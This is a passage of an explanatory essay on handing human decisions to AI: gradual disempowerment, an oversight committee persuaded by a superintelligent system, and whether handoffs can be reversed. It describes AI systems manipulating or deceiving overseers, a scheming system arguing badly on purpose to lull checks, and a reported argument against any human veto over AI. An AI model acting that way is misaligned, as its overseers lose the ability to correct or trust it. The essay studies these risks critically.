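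His argument that people will eventually know whether they have solved alignment also does not help anyone decide whether to switch on a superintelligent system. He reasons that if such a system could kill everyone, people who are still alive in 500 years will know that it was aligned. He also expects methods of inspecting AI systems to improve, which is a better reason for optimism.

### Whether a handoff would disenfranchise people

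The obvious objection to handing high-stakes decisions to AI is that people would lose their say in how they live. Bentham's Bulldog replies that most future minds may be digital and that human governments may well deny them any rights, so a handoff could reduce disenfranchisement overall. The handoff might even happen by giving digital minds the vote, since they would then outnumber human voters.

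This reply assumes that digital minds can have experiences and that AI rulers would protect them better than people would. Bentham's Bulldog thinks even a low probability that they have experiences is enough, because there could be billions of digital minds for every human. But with numbers that large, almost any benefit to digital minds would outweigh anything people lost. Someone who believes people have a right to govern themselves could reasonably reject AI rule, however many digital minds it would benefit.

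He also proposes a compromise in which people keep the solar system and AI systems decide what happens in the rest of the universe. Most people care much more about the solar system, so they might accept. But they would need some assurance that the AI systems would keep the agreement once nobody could enforce it.

Finally, he replies that democracy may matter only because it leads to good decisions. Voters already delegate decisions to representatives, and few people object that children can't vote. But voters can remove a representative, and children can vote once they grow up. The comparison would be closer if people could dismiss the AI systems.

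Bentham's Bulldog argues against a permanent human veto over AI by comparing it to letting an amateur overrule Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. The experiments on human-machine teams support him on average, since people often worsened the decisions of machines that outperformed them. But the tasks in those experiments had right answers, and there is no comparable way to tell who was wrong when a person vetoes an AI system's moral judgement.

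He suggests requiring the leading companies' AI systems to agree on a plan, to stop any company from using its AI to seize power. This would help if each system favoured its own maker, but it would help less against someone who could deceive all of them. Seymour's approval was a poor check on Claudius for the same reason, because both agents could fall for the same trick.

### Losing control without choosing to

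Adelstein told Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, that a handoff could take several political forms, including elected AI representatives. A handoff could also happen without anyone deciding on it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies this way even if no AI system ever tried to seize power.

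People influence large institutions deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. They also have influence because institutions depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may do more than voting to keep institutions serving human interests, but is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

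If AI systems can do the same work better or more cheaply, a company that keeps people in charge will lose business to one that doesn't. Governments face similar pressure from rival countries. Each replacement may be sensible by itself, but together they reduce the pressure people can exert by refusing to work. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on people's work. A general strike by half the workforce would cost it 40% of its revenue while it lasted. If only 10% of its revenue came from those taxes, the same strike would cost it 5%.

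Oil-rich states are a partial precedent, because governments funded by oil need less from their citizens and can pay soldiers and powerful families to stay loyal. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive such a change. Norway's government still needs people to staff its army, courts and tax offices, though. Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, thinks AI differs from earlier threats because it would remove even the need to keep some people happy and healthy enough to run institutions.

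An attempt to protect people in one area can weaken them in another. If the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still afford food and housing. But they then depend on the government for money, and it no longer needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would make the trend harder to reverse.

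### Replies to gradual disempowerment

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* objects that handing decisions to AI could be very good if the AI is aligned, since people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. It also raises the possibility that people could deal with the problems as they appear, because a slow loss of influence would produce years of evidence, whereas a violent takeover may leave no time to respond. Other critics add that honest AI advisers could warn people when an institution had stopped serving them, and that voters and courts could then correct it.

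Part of this dispute is about what "aligned" means. An AI system that does what its owner wants may help a company replace its staff or lobby against a tax, so alignment in this sense doesn't prevent gradual disempowerment. A system that pursued what humanity as a whole would want might prevent it, but that is much harder to build. The reply that honest AI advice would help voters is strongest in the early stages, while people still have the means to act on that advice.

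Other critics think people would fight back. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) points out that *Gradual Disempowerment* includes many feedback loops that make the problem worse but none that hold it back. Jedlička compares technology to an open door that people can decide not to go through. He also argues that the mere expectation of advanced AI could cause serious conflict, much as a rumour that a bank is failing can start a run on it. That conflict could slow the technology, reverse its spread or send different countries in different directions.

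This is a fair criticism of any forecast that assumes a smooth decline. But Jedlička gives reasons to expect resistance without showing that it would succeed, and his historical comparisons come from periods when factories and armies still needed people. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that resistance might fail because automated police could detect and stop protests before they grew. People would therefore have the most power to resist early on, when the losses are small and the benefits of AI are easiest to see.

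### The committee that always agrees

People could keep formal power over an AI system but no longer provide meaningful oversight. The forecast of the two handoffs includes a scenario in which a committee supervises a superintelligent AI system in July 2028. The system obeys the committee, but it makes nearly all the important decisions, including a complex treaty with its Chinese counterpart. Whenever the committee objected in the past, the system patiently explained why it was wrong, and the members eventually agreed, so they have stopped objecting.

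The members may have been right to agree, because the system may be wiser than they are. But if it were only very persuasive, they would also have heard an argument, found no flaw in it and changed their minds. In the experiments on political persuasion, false claims were about as convincing as true ones, so finding an argument convincing is weak evidence that it is good.

The committee's approval is weaker evidence that a proposal is good if the system could often persuade the committee to approve bad ones. Suppose nine out of ten proposals are good and the committee approves 99% of the good ones.

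| Bad proposals that the committee approves | Chance that an approved proposal is good |
|---|---|
| 10% | 98.9% |
| 50% | 94.7% |
| 99% | 90.0% |

In the last row, approval adds nothing to what the members knew before they met. Their record of approvals wouldn't reveal the problem, because a committee that can be persuaded to approve anything approves 99% of proposals, while a discerning one that rejects nine out of ten bad proposals would approve about 98% if 99% of the proposals were good.

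Outsiders could test the committee by writing some flawed proposals and having the system argue for them as well as it can. If the members accept most of these, their approval isn't much of a safeguard. If they reject most, the result is harder to interpret, because a scheming system might argue badly on purpose to give them false confidence. The members could also write down their own views before hearing the system's case, and a separate panel could examine the evidence without hearing the case at all. If only the people who talk to the system come to agree with it, they may be swayed more by its persuasiveness than by the evidence.

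These precautions fail if the system also controls the evidence. A president who makes every decision herself, but relies on AI-written briefings for all of them, may have handed over more control than she realises. Redwood Research wants AI systems not to manipulate the people in charge of them, but notes that someone still has to work out what manipulation means for a system far more capable than people. A true explanation might count as manipulation if it leaves out an inconvenient fact, or if the system chose it because the committee it is advising never resists that kind of argument.

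The members could concentrate on questions they can answer independently instead of judging each argument. For example, they could check whether the system stayed within its authority and whether its earlier predictions came true. A good record would be a better reason to trust the system than another convincing explanation.

### Taking decisions back

A handoff would be less dangerous if people could reverse it. Some writers think AI systems given control in an emergency might slow development, ask people about their values and later hand control back. These writers consider this likely enough that people should keep their own decision-making institutions in the meantime.

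Bentham's Bulldog would like any early handoff to include a legal process for reversing it, similar to a constitutional convention. But he doesn't accept that human control is the safer starting point, because people have also locked in harmful institutions for centuries. That is true, but people who keep control can still hand it over later, and they can reverse a handoff only if the AI systems agree or people still have the means to force them.

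Redwood Research would have the AI systems keep checking how well deference to them is going and bring people back if that seemed better. This could work if the systems are honest and notice their own mistakes. But if their judgement is the problem, they would be using that same judgement to decide whether to bring people back.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* argues that delegating decisions to AI permanently disempowers people only when they have no realistic way to restore their influence. Besides a legal right to take decisions back, people therefore need accurate information that doesn't come from the system they are replacing, the technical means to switch it off, and the ability to do its work.

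Critics of the plan to keep human institutions in reserve say that the institutions' ability to govern would decay while they still appeared intact. A parliament could go on meeting and reviewing AI proposals, but its members would get no practice at devising plans, choosing a course under pressure and carrying it out. Without that practice, they would eventually get worse at reviewing too, and the better the AI performed, the less likely anyone would be to notice.

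The evidence that individuals lose their skills is mixed, but an organization could lose those skills through staff turnover even if nobody forgot anything, as Bainbridge feared would happen in automated plants. If a tenth of a finance ministry's experienced officials leave each year and their replacements never prepare a budget themselves, only about a third of the officials who have prepared one will remain after ten years.

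Regular practice, such as preparing every fifth budget without AI, could preserve officials' skills, but a government under pressure from rivals would be tempted to stop the practice. Practice also wouldn't prepare officials for an economy that had begun to change faster than they could respond. A government could limit these risks by first handing over decisions that its staff can reverse within weeks, and by keeping the power to appoint, replace and switch off the AI.
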